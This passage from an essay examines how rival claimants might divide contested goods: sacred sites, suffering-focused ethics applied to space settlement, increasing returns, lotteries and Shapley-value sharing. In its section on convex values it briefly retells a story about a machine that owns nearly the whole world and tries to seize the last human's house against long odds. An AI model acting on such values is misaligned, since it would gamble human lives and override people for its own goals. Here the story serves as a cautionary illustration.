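A larger online survey then asked about nuclear energy and nuclear weapons separately. Of 1,418 Iranians asked about energy, 14% said that Iran should not stop the programme however great the benefits. When the deal included $40 billion or a threat of sanctions, these people approved of it less and expected more public anger, although the drop in approval was barely statistically significant. Of 579 people asked about weapons, 13% took the same absolute position, but the money and the threat made no difference to them. So offers don't always backfire, even with people who say they would refuse any offer. Ginges and Atran helped run most of this research, and replications by unconnected teams would make it more convincing.

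### Can rivals share a sacred site?

Hassner is pessimistic about sharing sacred sites. According to summaries of his work on *Holy Places*, he argues that rival groups can share only small folk sites at the margins of their religions, where sharing matters least. Ben Ami Naama's review of *War on Sacred Grounds* lists some solutions that Hassner says have failed, such as separate visiting times and barriers between groups. Hassner thinks divisions imposed by an outside power tend to be unstable and to break down when the balance of power changes.

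Kono objects that any physical place is divisible, and suspects that governments and institutions do more to cause these conflicts than the nature of the sites. He would keep claims that a place is indivisible out of negotiations. This may be good advice for diplomats, but it doesn't change what believers want, and a treaty that gives them half the site doesn't help them if they regard half as worthless.

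In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis distinguishes sacred land, such as a whole country, from a sacred space, such as a temple. The idea of a holy land is often abstract and may not match any exact border, so people can give up territory while keeping the idea intact. From 1972, Israeli governments declared that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, yet Israel handed over the government of Gaza in 1993 and removed its settlements there in 2005. Sosis accepts that sacred spaces are generally indivisible, so his argument offers more hope of compromise over the West Bank than over the Temple Mount.

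Religious leaders can also change what their followers regard as sacred. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of polygamy, a defining practice of the Mormon Church that an outside observer in the 1880s might have called non-negotiable. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

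Rival claimants can also divide authority over a site without dividing the ground. Breger (2021) describes separating sovereignty over the Temple Mount into administration, access, prayer, security and dispute resolution. He adds that many Jews and Arabs feel they have to show who is in charge. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland has discussed avoiding that question by declaring that sovereignty belongs to God.

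This kind of division has existed since Israel captured the site in 1967. Israel controls security, a Muslim trust runs the site, and Jews may visit but not pray. Many Orthodox rabbis made this easier to accept by forbidding Jews to enter, because they might walk on the holiest ground. Hassner counts the arrangement as a success, although violence broke out over the site in 2000.

In August 2026, police allowed Jewish men to take prayer books onto the Temple Mount for the first time, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish men permitted to pray on Temple Mount with prayer books*. In October, Sivan Tahel's *We Are the Sovereign, on the Temple Mount Too* (2026) reported that police were also letting Jews sing and prostrate themselves there, while Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said nothing had changed. The two sides have lived with a division of functions for almost sixty years, but neither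 has given up its claim to the whole site, so whichever side gains power still has a reason to try to change the arrangement.

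## Views that give priority to reducing suffering

The bodhisattva's vow to free all beings from suffering has secular counterparts. Hana, for example, thinks morality is above all about preventing suffering. She would be content if nobody ever used an empty galaxy, because no one suffers there. But if other people are going to settle it, she may want control of it as much as Ben, who sees room there for countless happy lives.

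### Versions of the view

Negative utilitarians hold that we should minimise suffering, or at least that suffering counts for more than happiness. The idea goes back to remarks by Karl Popper, who meant them as a rule of thumb for public policy and not as a complete moral theory. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, distinguishes four versions:

- Absolute: only suffering counts.
- Lexical: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can make up for any suffering, however slight.
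- Lexical threshold: happiness can make up for mild suffering, but there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can make up for.
- Weak: enough happiness can make up for any suffering, but suffering counts for more.

People can also give priority to suffering without being utilitarians. Knutsson and Vinding's general introduction to suffering-focused ethics includes views that combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights to life and autonomy. Mayerfeld (1999) argues in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* that preventing suffering matters more than promoting happiness, and that our duty to relieve suffering is much stronger than most of us acknowledge. Mathison (2018) makes a related claim about individual wellbeing in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, that pain is worse for someone than equally intense pleasure is good for them.

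### The case for giving suffering priority

In 2011, people in South Korea buried 1.4 million pigs alive. Brian Tomasik, who has written widely on reducing suffering, asks in *Omelas and Space Colonization* whether we should use our resources to prevent such suffering or to create happy beings to "compensate" for it. He also asks whether you would bury the pigs yourself if doing so would create the happy beings. Hana would refuse, because the pigs are in agony and beings who never exist lack nothing. Ben might also refuse, but only because he thinks inflicting harm is wrong, so we would learn little from his refusal about how he ranks outcomes.

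Knutsson and Vinding stress that someone in unbearable pain may judge that nothing could make up for it, and they don't see how happiness elsewhere could show that person is wrong. They also point out that emergencies are about suffering and other harms, not about making contented people happier.

Another argument comes from population ethics. Total utilitarianism implies that a world of very happy people is worse than some world in which a larger number live in torment, as long as enough others have lives barely worth living. In *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, Ajantaival (2021) treats avoiding this "Very Repugnant Conclusion" as an advantage of views without positive value. Weak negative utilitarianism doesn't avoid it, because a finite weight on suffering only raises the number of barely good lives required. Ben can reply that the problem comes from adding up tiny benefits,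 and that the trade would seem less repugnant if the other lives were wonderful.

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar bases his argument on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. The absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Not creating a person therefore prevents all the pain in that person's life and deprives nobody of its pleasures. Benatar concludes that coming into existence harms even very happy people if their lives contain any pain. He also thinks a life can be worth continuing once it has begun. Someone with his view could therefore use resources to improve existing people's lives, but would see each new person as a loss.

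Knutsson and Vinding go further and find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. On their account, a life can be flawed or flawless, but it cannot be better than flawless. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, reports never having noticed an experience better than neutral, and describes the main feeling at moments of great success as relief. Many people would report the opposite. Knutsson suggests that the disagreement is partly about which experiences to call positive, and is unsure what more anyone can say to settle it.

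Ajantaival calls views without positive value "minimalist". Minimalists can still think a life is very worth living because of what it does for others. But they think nothing in a sealed box can make the world better if the box never affects anything outside it. They would say the same of a galaxy so far away that its inhabitants never help anyone else.

### Why expansion adds nothing at best

Suppose a world without suffering has value 0 and one star system full of suffering has value −1. On the absolute version, no future can score above 0. An empty star scores 0, so even the best use of it adds nothing, and the returns curve for empty stars is flat. On the lexical versions, happy settlements would be an improvement if they were certain to be free of suffering. But these versions violate the continuity condition of the gamble method, so they have no ordinary returns curve.

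On these views, the curve of value against resources slopes downwards if it is based on what settlers are likely to do rather than the best they could do. If each settled system has a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming a place of terrible suffering, expected harm grows in proportion to the number of systems. A civilisation around one star would almost certainly avoid this outcome, but one with 10²² systems should expect about ten trillion such places.

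Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, describes several ways that settling space could increase suffering. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, where most would die soon after birth. They might also run detailed simulations of animals and people, or use computer programs that learn through something like pain. Tomasik's personal estimate is that there is about a 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to similar warnings from the philosopher Phil Torres. It accepts that such risks belong in any discussion of humanity's future in space, but warns that taking the sceptics too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing there.

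### When expansion turns from good to bad

Suppose a civilisation has N star systems. It uses a fraction q of its resources in ways that produce suffering and the rest in ways that produce happiness. If one system's worth of happiness counts as 1 and one system's worth of suffering counts as −w, the civilisation's total value is

V = N × [(1 − q) − wq].

This is zero when q = 1/(1 + w). The size of the civilisation affects how good or bad it is, but not whether it is good or bad.

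| Weight on suffering, w | Break-even q | Systems of suffering allowed out of 10²² | Value per system if q is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 10¹⁶ | about −10,000 |
| Strict priority | 0 | none | worse than an empty universe |

At q = 1%, everyone with a weight of 100 or more opposes expansion. This is consistent with *Three types of negative utilitarianism* (Tomasik, 2013), which says that the different versions have roughly the same practical conclusions. Their conclusions differ when suffering is very rare. In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child. If the city has 100,000 people, q is about 0.001%, so Omelas is good on balance at a weight of 100 and bad at a weight of 1 million. Tomasik expects a civilisation spread across space to contain much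 more suffering relative to its happiness than Omelas does.

If q is uncertain, its expected value is what matters. Suppose there is a 99% chance that settlers avoid suffering entirely and a 1% chance that they devote a tenth of their resources to it. The expected q is 0.1%, so expansion is worthwhile with a weight of 100. With a weight of 1 million, it is about a thousand times as bad as a perfect settlement would be good. Under strict priority, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering is enough to rule it out. (The formula also assumes that happiness has no ceiling. If goods and bads were added separately and happiness had one, the break-even q would fall as N grew.)

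Ord doubts that w means anything, because there is no natural unit for comparing happiness with suffering. In reply, Benthamite suggests comparing the happiest brain that a given number of particles could form with the one that would suffer most. That works for this example, since q is a share of resources, but w then depends on both how intense the two experiences are and how much each matters at a given intensity. Some critics of suffering-focused views expect the best possible pleasure and the worst possible suffering to be equally intense, which would suggest a weight of 1. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* answers that the two could be equally intense without mattering equally.

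### Expansion and control

Hana gains nothing by filling empty stars, but she may gain a lot by controlling them, depending on what would happen there otherwise.

| What would happen without her | What Hana gains from controlling more stars |
|---|---|
| The stars stay empty | Nothing |
| Settlers keep suffering out | Almost nothing beyond what she needs for research and inspections |
| Settlers cause some suffering around every star | The same amount for each star, until she has them all |
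| Animals go on suffering on scattered planets | More for each planet she can help, until none are left |

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, expects negative utilitarians to want some computing power for working out how to reduce suffering, but not vast amounts, because they aren't trying to fill the universe with anything. If Hana needs resources only for this, she is satiable. But suppose settlers will take every star she doesn't hold and use 1% of its resources in ways that cause suffering. Every thousand stars she keeps empty then prevent ten stars' worth of suffering. The amount she prevents is proportional to the number of stars she controls, so she wants every star in the affectable universe, even though she would leave them all unused.

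Hana might also want resources to relieve suffering that already exists. Mayerfeld accepts that a duty to relieve suffering covers animals harmed by natural conditions or by other animals. Vinding argues in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) that people exaggerate the moral difference between causing suffering and failing to prevent it. If both are right, wild animals on a distant planet have nearly as strong a claim on Hana as victims of her own actions.

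The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to such planets. Tomasik is doubtful, since nobody has found alien animals and they might not be conscious. The rescuers could also cause more suffering than they relieve. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so if rescuers settled a similar system and used all of its star's energy, even a tiny rate of suffering among them could add up to more than all the suffering on the original planet.

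Hana might even favour expansion if it kept out settlers who would cause more suffering. In one of Tomasik's examples, human settlement of a region would cause 0.5 units of suffering and alien settlement would cause 1. Humans should settle the region if the chance that aliens otherwise would is above 50%. If there is an even chance that people with humane values would lose control of the settlement, and the result would be as bad as alien settlement, the expected harm rises to 0.75 and the threshold to 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come, but someone who was that confident would want humanity to claim as many stars as it could reach.

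### World destruction and other objections

According to Knutsson, the most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it implies that anyone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem for his own theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart made the argument in English in 1958.

Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. A traditional utilitarian should approve of killing the inhabitants of a paradise free of suffering and replacing them with slightly happier beings, while a negative utilitarian has no reason to. Knutsson also finds it less objectionable to kill to prevent suffering, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, than to kill to create more happiness. And killing everyone on Earth might not reduce suffering, because animals that suffer could evolve again, or a crueller civilisation could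 settle space instead.

This is a good reply to Ben, but not to someone who objects that people have a right to live. Hana can also accept that right. She would then refuse to destroy anything, but could still think that an empty universe is at least as good as any other. That judgment is enough to make her returns curve flat.

In Ord's other objections, a utopia full of love and joy faces a threat that would leave its people with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes, though nobody would suffer. The absolute version implies that this change doesn't matter, and the lexical version implies that we should bring it about if that would save one person from pricking a thumb. Knutsson's view that nothing is better than neutral offers a reply. On this view, if these people are never bored and never miss anything, they have lost nothing that matters, though few people would believe this about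 their own lives.

A lexical threshold avoids the rose thorn problem but faces another. Ord imagines a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely different from the next. If each is only finitely worse than the next, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, so enough happiness can make up for it. To keep her threshold, Hana would have to say that some barely noticeable difference in suffering or happiness is infinitely important.

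Hana could instead give up the threshold, which would change little in practice. If there are 1,000 steps from a pinprick to agony and each doubles how bad the pain is, agony is about 10³⁰¹ times as bad as a pinprick. Even if one happy life could make up for a billion pinpricks, Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives would make up for only 10⁶¹ pinpricks. She would then agree that some amount of happiness could outweigh agony, but deny that the affectable universe has room for that much.

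Ord's main argument applies to every version. People often accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, for instance when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Suppose everyone accepted 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, measured by their effect on each person's wellbeing. Everyone would be better off, but anyone who gives suffering more than twice the weight of happiness must call the result worse.

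The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* discusses a harsher case from Johan Gustafsson. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, minimising total suffering means choosing the torture once there are more than a trillion people. Hana can avoid this result by giving extreme suffering absolute priority over pinpricks, but that brings back the problem of where to draw the line.

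The sprint for the bus is less of a problem if she lets people make such trades within their own lives. Knutsson and Vinding's emphasis on consent gives some support to this. But it doesn't help Ben much, because the people who would suffer in his new galaxies can't agree to the risk before they exist.

### What Hana would ask of others

Tomasik suggests that people like Hana let others settle space in return for safeguards. They might ask settlers not to spread wildlife or run simulations in which anyone suffers. The suffering would be like pollution, and those who care most about it could give up stars if others agreed to stop causing it.

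Suppose that without a deal, Hana would get 5% of the stars and leave them empty, while Ben would get 95%. Ben cares only about the number of happy lives, and he plans to use programs that suffer because painless ones would leave him with 2% fewer lives per star. If Hana gives him her stars in exchange for a ban on painful programs, he gets 98% of the lives he could have had with every star and no ban, instead of 95%. Hana prevents the suffering by giving up stars she would never have used. In general, Ben gains if the percentage of lives per star he loses to the ban is smaller than the percentage of all stars Hana gives him. If painless programs would leave him with 10% fewer lives per star, he should refuse, though Hana could still offer to ban only the most painful programs.

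People give up more by accepting limits when the suffering is part of something they value. Some deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the painful deaths. Tomasik imagines them competing with animal welfarists who would remove most wildlife, where each side has an even chance of getting its way. The two could agree to remove 60% of the animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need. Each side might then be certain to get about 60% of what it wants, instead of having a 50% chance of getting everything.

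Safeguards can also be hard to check. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, is about 110 million light years across, so a report from its edge would take 55 million years to reach the centre. Tomasik thinks the best time to reach an agreement is before the first ships leave. Even then, the agreement would have to bind settlers and their descendants for billions of years.

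How safe Ben's galaxies must be depends on how much weight Hana gives to suffering. If that weight is finite, she can welcome his plans once he keeps expected suffering below the break-even level. If she gives suffering strict priority, she would welcome them only with a guarantee against suffering. The surest guarantee is for him to stay at home, but he would then give up almost everything he wants. If she can't stop him from leaving, any safeguard that reduces expected suffering is better for her than none. She would therefore be willing to give up resources for even modest safeguards, but this also gives unscrupulous people a reason to threaten to cause suffering unless she hands over resources.

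## Increasing returns and the case for lotteries

Most of the people described so far would be at least as happy with a sure half of the stars as with a coin toss for all of them. Someone whose value grows faster than their resources should prefer the toss. Tomasik gives the example of someone who believes the value of a happy brain is proportional to the square of its size. A brain made from half of all matter is then worth a quarter as much as one made from all of it, so an even chance of all the matter is twice as good as a guaranteed half. He thinks such people are rare but that we should allow for them.

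Suppose Ivan and Julia both hold this view. Ivan wants the brain to think about mathematics, Julia wants it to enjoy music, and neither sees any value in the other's project. (If they wanted the same brain, they could simply build it together.)

### Why a chance of everything beats an equal share

Let v be a returns curve with total resources scaled to 1 and v(0) = 0. The curve is convex if, for any amounts a and b and any probability p,

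v(pa + (1 − p)b) ≤ p·v(a) + (1 − p)·v(b).

In other words, a gamble between two amounts is at least as good as getting their average for sure. Now let a be everything, b nothing and p = 1/n. Since v(0) = 0, this becomes

v(1/n) ≤ v(1)/n.

The left side is the value of getting 1/n of the resources for certain, and the right side is the expected value of a 1/n chance of getting everything. So each of n claimants does at least as well with a lottery as with an equal split, and strictly better unless the curve is a straight line. By the same reasoning, someone who could get 30% of the resources for certain does better with a 30% chance of everything, so claimants of unequal power can toss a biased coin, as a commenter on the essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests.

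With two claimants, this is the earlier choice between a sure half and a coin toss for everything. The toss was better both for x² and for a threshold at 80%. The table gives the figures for ten claimants.

| Curve | Value of a sure tenth | Value of a 10% chance of everything | Sure share that would be as good as the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 0.1 | 32% |
| threshold at 80% | 0 | 0.1 | 80% |

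With v = x², the lottery is ten times as good for each of the ten people as an equal split. To give up their ticket, each person would need a guaranteed 32% of the resources, which adds up to more than three times what exists.

The threshold curve isn't convex, because someone who already has 80% of the resources would be foolish to gamble it for the rest. But the lottery result holds for any curve, convex or not, on which an nth of the resources is worth no more than an nth of the maximum value.

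### Increasing returns in value and in production

Some people have increasing returns because of what they want. Forethought mentions people who might want more galactic-scale art installations than a rival has. If two such rivals have the same number, neither gets what they want. Strictly, this preference has no returns curve in one person's resources alone, since it also depends on the rival's. For the same reason, the rivalry takes few resources to settle. The rivals could draw lots, let the winner build two installations and the loser one, and leave every other galaxy to other people.

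Other ideals count for much more if they hold everywhere. Suppose two movements each want their own language to become humanity's common language. If a share s of people speak a language, about s² of all pairs of people can use it to talk to each other. If each movement wins over half the world, each gets a quarter of the pairs. A purist who values the language only if everyone speaks it has a threshold at 100%.

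Some goods have value only above a minimum size. For someone who wants a wilderness where you can walk for a month without seeing a road, one half as wide may be worth nothing.

Returns can also increase because of how people produce things, even if they want ordinary things. Two bakers have $100 each, and an oven costs $80. If each buys an oven, each has $20 left for flour. If they share one, they have $120 left for flour, or $60 each.

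David Schmidtz (2012), in *On the Utility of Equal Shares*, rejects the familiar argument that wealth should be shared equally because a unit of it does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. The Mises Review's *The Myth of Redistributive Justice* (2006) quotes his example about production, in which Joe Rich has nothing better to do with his second unit of corn than plant it. If society gives that unit to somebody hungry, there is less seed for next year. Suppose a planted unit yields three. Then dividing two units equally feeds two people now and leaves no harvest, while leaving both with Joe feeds one person now and produces three units later.

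Schmidtz claims only that diminishing returns can count against equal shares in a world of production, depending on who starts with what and how production works. His example gives a reason against dividing the seed, but not against dividing the harvest if Joe's neighbour can survive until then.

The cryptographer Wei Dai describes a case of increasing returns on a far larger scale. Every useful activity produces entropy, for instance as waste heat, and an advanced civilisation has to put it somewhere. The entropy a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass, so one black hole of mass 2 can hold twice as much as two of mass 1. Returns would therefore keep increasing for as long as people could bring more matter together, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that returns to scale even out at the largest scales. The expansion of space limits how much matter people could gather,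 because distant clusters of galaxies are moving apart.

### When to pool resources and when to draw lots

A returns curve combines production and value. If x units of resources produce an output f(x), and an output y has value u(y), then the value of x units is v(x) = u(f(x)). Two people can have the same curve for different reasons, and the reason determines which arrangement suits them. The table shows the value to two people who each start with half the resources.

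| Output f(x) | Value u(y) | Each works alone | One wins all the resources | They pool and split the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | √y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| x² | y | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x | y² | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x² | y² | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the first row, convex production and concave value cancel out to give a straight returns curve. These people should pool their resources, which makes both of them 41% better off than either alternative. You can't tell this from the curve alone, which implies only that they should be indifferent to tossing a coin. In the second row, pooling and the lottery have the same expected value, but only pooling guarantees it to both people. In the third row, pooling achieves nothing, because each person wants the whole output.

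People in the last row should pool their resources to produce as much as possible, then draw lots for the output. So should Ivan and Julia if their brains depend on a black hole to absorb waste heat.

### How to divide a shared black hole

If people pool their matter in one black hole, they have to decide how to divide its capacity. Suppose Ivan has 3 units of matter and Julia has 2, and a black hole of mass m can absorb m² units of entropy. Alone, Ivan would have a capacity of 9 and Julia 4. Together they would have 5² = 25, which is 12 more than their separate capacities combined, and neither could produce the extra 12 without the other.

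Wei Dai's solution is the Shapley value, which gives each person the average of what they add over every order in which people could join. If Ivan joins first, he adds 9 and Julia adds 16. If Julia joins first, she adds 4 and Ivan adds 21. So Ivan gets (9 + 21)/2 = 15 and Julia gets (4 + 16)/2 = 10.

The same method works for any number of people. When we expand the square of the total mass M, each person i contributes mᵢ², and each pair i and j contributes 2mᵢmⱼ. The pair's amount goes to whichever of them joins second. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets mᵢmⱼ on average. Person i's total is therefore

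mᵢ² + mᵢ × (everyone else's mass) = mᵢ × M.

Everyone gets a share in proportion to their mass, and nobody has a reason to leave. A group with combined mass G would have a capacity of G² on its own but gets G × M if it stays, which is more.

The Shapley value matches proportional shares here because capacity grows with the square of mass. The two match only when output is a combination of a linear and a quadratic term. If capacity grew with the cube of mass, Ivan and Julia would have 125 units together. The Shapley value would give Ivan 72 and Julia 53, while proportional shares would be 75 and 50.

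It isn't obvious whether Shapley shares or proportional shares are fairer. The Shapley value is the only rule that always shares out the full amount, treats interchangeable people alike, gives nothing to people who add nothing, and gives each person the same total whether two problems are solved separately or together. But people can manipulate it by transferring resources to each other. Suppose output is the cube of total resources, and Julia has 2 units, Ivan has 1 and a friend of Julia's has none. Julia gets 17 and Ivan gets 10. If Julia first gives her friend one unit, everyone gets 9, so she and her friend get 18 between them instead of 17. With proportional shares, they would get 18 either way.

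Both rules divide only the capacity, which may not be what people ultimately care about. If the value of each person's brain grows with the square of its capacity, Ivan's 15 units are worth 225, but a 60% chance of all 25 is worth 375. Julia's 10 units are worth 100, but a 40% chance of all 25 is worth 250. Both would therefore prefer a lottery for all 25 units, with their Shapley shares as the odds, to dividing the units.

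### The case against convex values

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons for dismissing values that grow faster than resources. The first is that they violate separability. If value is the square of the number of happy star systems, a new happy system adds 1 when there are no others and 5 when there are already two. On this view, a woman on a distant planet would matter more if a trillion planets she will never hear of were also happy.

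If the square applies to the whole universe, aliens also remove most of the reason for a lottery. When B systems already exist and we add x, the gain is

(B + x)² − B² = 2Bx + x².

This curve is almost straight when B is much larger than x, much like the average view that Tarsney and Thomas examine. If aliens already have a hundred times as much as we could add, a 50% chance of adding all of it is only 0.25% better than adding half for certain. An exponential curve keeps its shape whatever the background, so a large background doesn't reduce the gamble's advantage.

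Their second reason is that such views are "ultra-fanatical", because they favour a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster. Whether this is true depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose waiting until it is safe to leave would mean losing one billionth of all reachable resources. Ben should accept an extinction risk of up to one in a billion to avoid the wait. With v = x², Ivan should accept about two in a billion, which is still a very small risk. For the acceptable risk to reach 50%, value would have to grow with roughly the 700 millionth power of resources.

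If values are exponential, so that each additional star doubles the value of the future, one more star is worth a 50% risk of extinction, and ten more are worth a 99.9% risk. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* includes a story about a machine with exponential values that owns the whole world except one house, where the last human lives with a bomb that can destroy everything. The machine tries to seize the house even though its best plan has only a one in eighty billion chance of working.

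Long shots are a greater danger to Ivan than small delays. He should stake everything he has on any chance better than one in a million of getting a thousand times as much, while Ben would want a chance of at least one in a thousand. Ivan should also accept every fair double-or-nothing bet. After 20 in a row, his expected value is a million times what it was, but the chance that he has anything left is less than one in a million. Another commenter on the essay concludes that we are unlikely to meet a powerful agent of this kind. However, each bet needs an opponent who can match his stake, and someone who already holds half of everything can make only one.

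### What can be said for them

The best examples of increasing returns are things that must be complete to work. A proof fails if one step is missing, and half a bell doesn't ring. Someone might think minds are similar. If a richer experience needs many parts of a brain to work together, one large brain could be worth more than two half its size. Ivan's view would then be no stranger than the idea that goods can be worth more together than apart.

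Valuing variety can also favour concentrating resources. If many universes exist, people in separate universes may unknowingly live near-identical lives. People in one civilisation can make sure their lives differ, so a large civilisation might contain more variety than several small ones of the same total size.

These arguments support increasing returns only up to some size. Suppose Ivan's ideal brain needs one galaxy, and a second brain is worth as much as the first. His curve is then a staircase with 20 billion equal steps. He should gamble when he has less than one galaxy, but at the scale of the universe his curve is practically straight and regions are separable. He and Julia could take ten billion galaxies each without needing a lottery. This seems to be the most defensible kind of convex value, and it avoids both of Moorhouse and MacAskill's objections at large scales. The hard cases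 are ideals that need the whole universe to be worth anything.

Even a slight preference for increasing returns can matter in a large enough future. Suppose someone values x stars at x + 10⁻⁹x². The second term is negligible at a thousand stars, equals the first term at a billion, and is 10¹³ times the first term at 10²² stars.

### Are lotteries fair?

If we add up the value to Ivan and Julia, an equal split scores 0.5, while giving everything to either one scores 1. Tossing a coin to decide who gets everything also scores 1. The total is a reason not to split, but not a reason to toss a coin instead of just choosing Ivan.

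The economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case in 1967 to criticise John Harsanyi's utilitarian theory. He thought the coin toss was better because it gives the other person a fair chance. But under the independence axiom, a gamble between two equally good outcomes is no better than either. Anyone who agrees with Diamond must therefore either give up the axiom as a condition on what is better for society or count the unfairness of choosing Ivan without a draw as part of the outcome.

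John Broome argues that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. When people have equal claims to something only one of them can have, a lottery gives them equal chances. This is an imperfect substitute for equal satisfaction, because the loser still gets nothing. When people can share a good without ruining it, sharing is fairer, so Broome's argument supports a lottery for Ivan and Julia but not for two people like Ben.

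People who draw lots for the stars would also be deciding for descendants who had no part in the draw. A fair procedure may make people more willing to accept the result, as when a fair draft selects them for an army, but that willingness may not last for a million years.

### Why the loser might not comply

The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) treats war as a lottery that destroys part of the prize. In his model, two states want a territory they can't divide. State A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. If the undamaged territory is worth 1 to each state, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A lottery for the undamaged territory with the same odds is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, so both prefer it to war. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, and the lottery is worth 0.6 and 0.4.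 States that like risk would also prefer the lottery.

Powell therefore denies that indivisible goods, such as the sacred places Hassner studied, are enough to explain why people fight. The problem with a lottery is that the loser has a reason to break the deal. If B loses the draw, it gets nothing by keeping its word and 0.32 by going to war. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which is useful only if the losing side can't refuse to comply or take the case to court.

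Giving the lottery's loser some of the resources is a poor solution when values are convex. If both sides have v = x², where x is their share of the resources, and the winner hands over 10%, the winner's value falls from 1 to 0.81 while the loser's rises from 0 to only 0.01. If each side instead needs 80% of the resources to get any value, and gets no more value beyond that, the winner can give up 20% without losing any value, but the loser gains nothing from it.

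Making sure the loser can't fight would work better. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable. Tomasik suggests that all factions could agree on a single payload for every ship before any leave, so nobody could take more than their share. Ivan and Julia could draw lots first and load only the winner's plans, although those plans would have to last as long as Hana's safeguards.

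### Taking turns and drawing many times

Taking turns avoids a permanent loser. If value adds up over time, holding everything half the time is worth 0.5 for certain, the same as the lottery's expected value. Turns suit a house or a shrine better than a star whose fuel one owner can burn. They also fail if the ideal has to last forever, and the first owner may refuse to hand over the resources. Impatience makes the first turn more valuable. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the first owner gets 73% of the total discounted time with 100-year turns, but only 50.2% with one-year turns.

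Ivan and Julia could instead divide the universe into regions of equal size and toss a coin for each. This is less risky, but it loses most of the benefit of a lottery if value depends on a person's total holdings. The table shows each person's expected value.

| Regions drawn separately | v = x² | Threshold at 80% of everything | One complete project per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
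| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.055 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | less than one in a billion | 0.5 |

If many regions are each assigned by a separate draw, each person almost certainly gets close to half. For someone with v = x², that is little better than an equal split, and someone who needs 80% has almost no chance of getting it. Separate draws work well only when each region is large enough for a complete project. They are then most useful if some regions are better than others, since otherwise each person could take half of them. They are also easier to enforce, because someone who has just lost one region out of a hundred would risk the others by starting a war.

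## What people's judgments about large numbers show

Eva puts a low ceiling on value because she would rather have a guaranteed common-sense utopia than a tiny chance of something better, however much better. Many people seem to share that judgment. If it expresses what they care about, most of humanity could be content with very few stars. But people also respond weakly to numbers when the numbers clearly matter, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. People who share Eva's judgment may simply be unable to picture 10²² star systems. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask more generally whether conflicts between utilitarianism and our intuitions point to a problem with the theory or with the intuitions.

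### Paying to save birds

The best-known evidence comes from a survey in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Exxon expected a lawsuit after the Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in 1989, so it hired economists to test whether surveys can put a price on damage to nature. The researchers asked 1,205 people about migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. Wire nets over the ponds would save the birds, and oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Each person read one estimate of how many deaths the nets would prevent each year (2,000, 20,000 or 200,000), then stated the most their household would agree to pay each year.

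The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If these payments reflected how value grows with the number of birds saved, value would grow with roughly the 0.02 power of that number, and saving a single bird would be worth $68 a year. Hardly anyone believes that, so the answers can't be a straightforward report of how much people value birds.

One explanation is that the questionnaire also gave each number as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl in the region: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". Anyone who judged by the shares saw three similarly small problems.

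Economists have argued about such results ever since, partly because courts may use these surveys to set damages. In 1993 a panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended that researchers check whether people would pay more for a larger amount of a good. Critics said few independent tests existed, but Richard Carson replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that there were more than 30. Whitehead (2024) answers a paper in which Desvousges and two co-authors accused him of a dozen mistakes.

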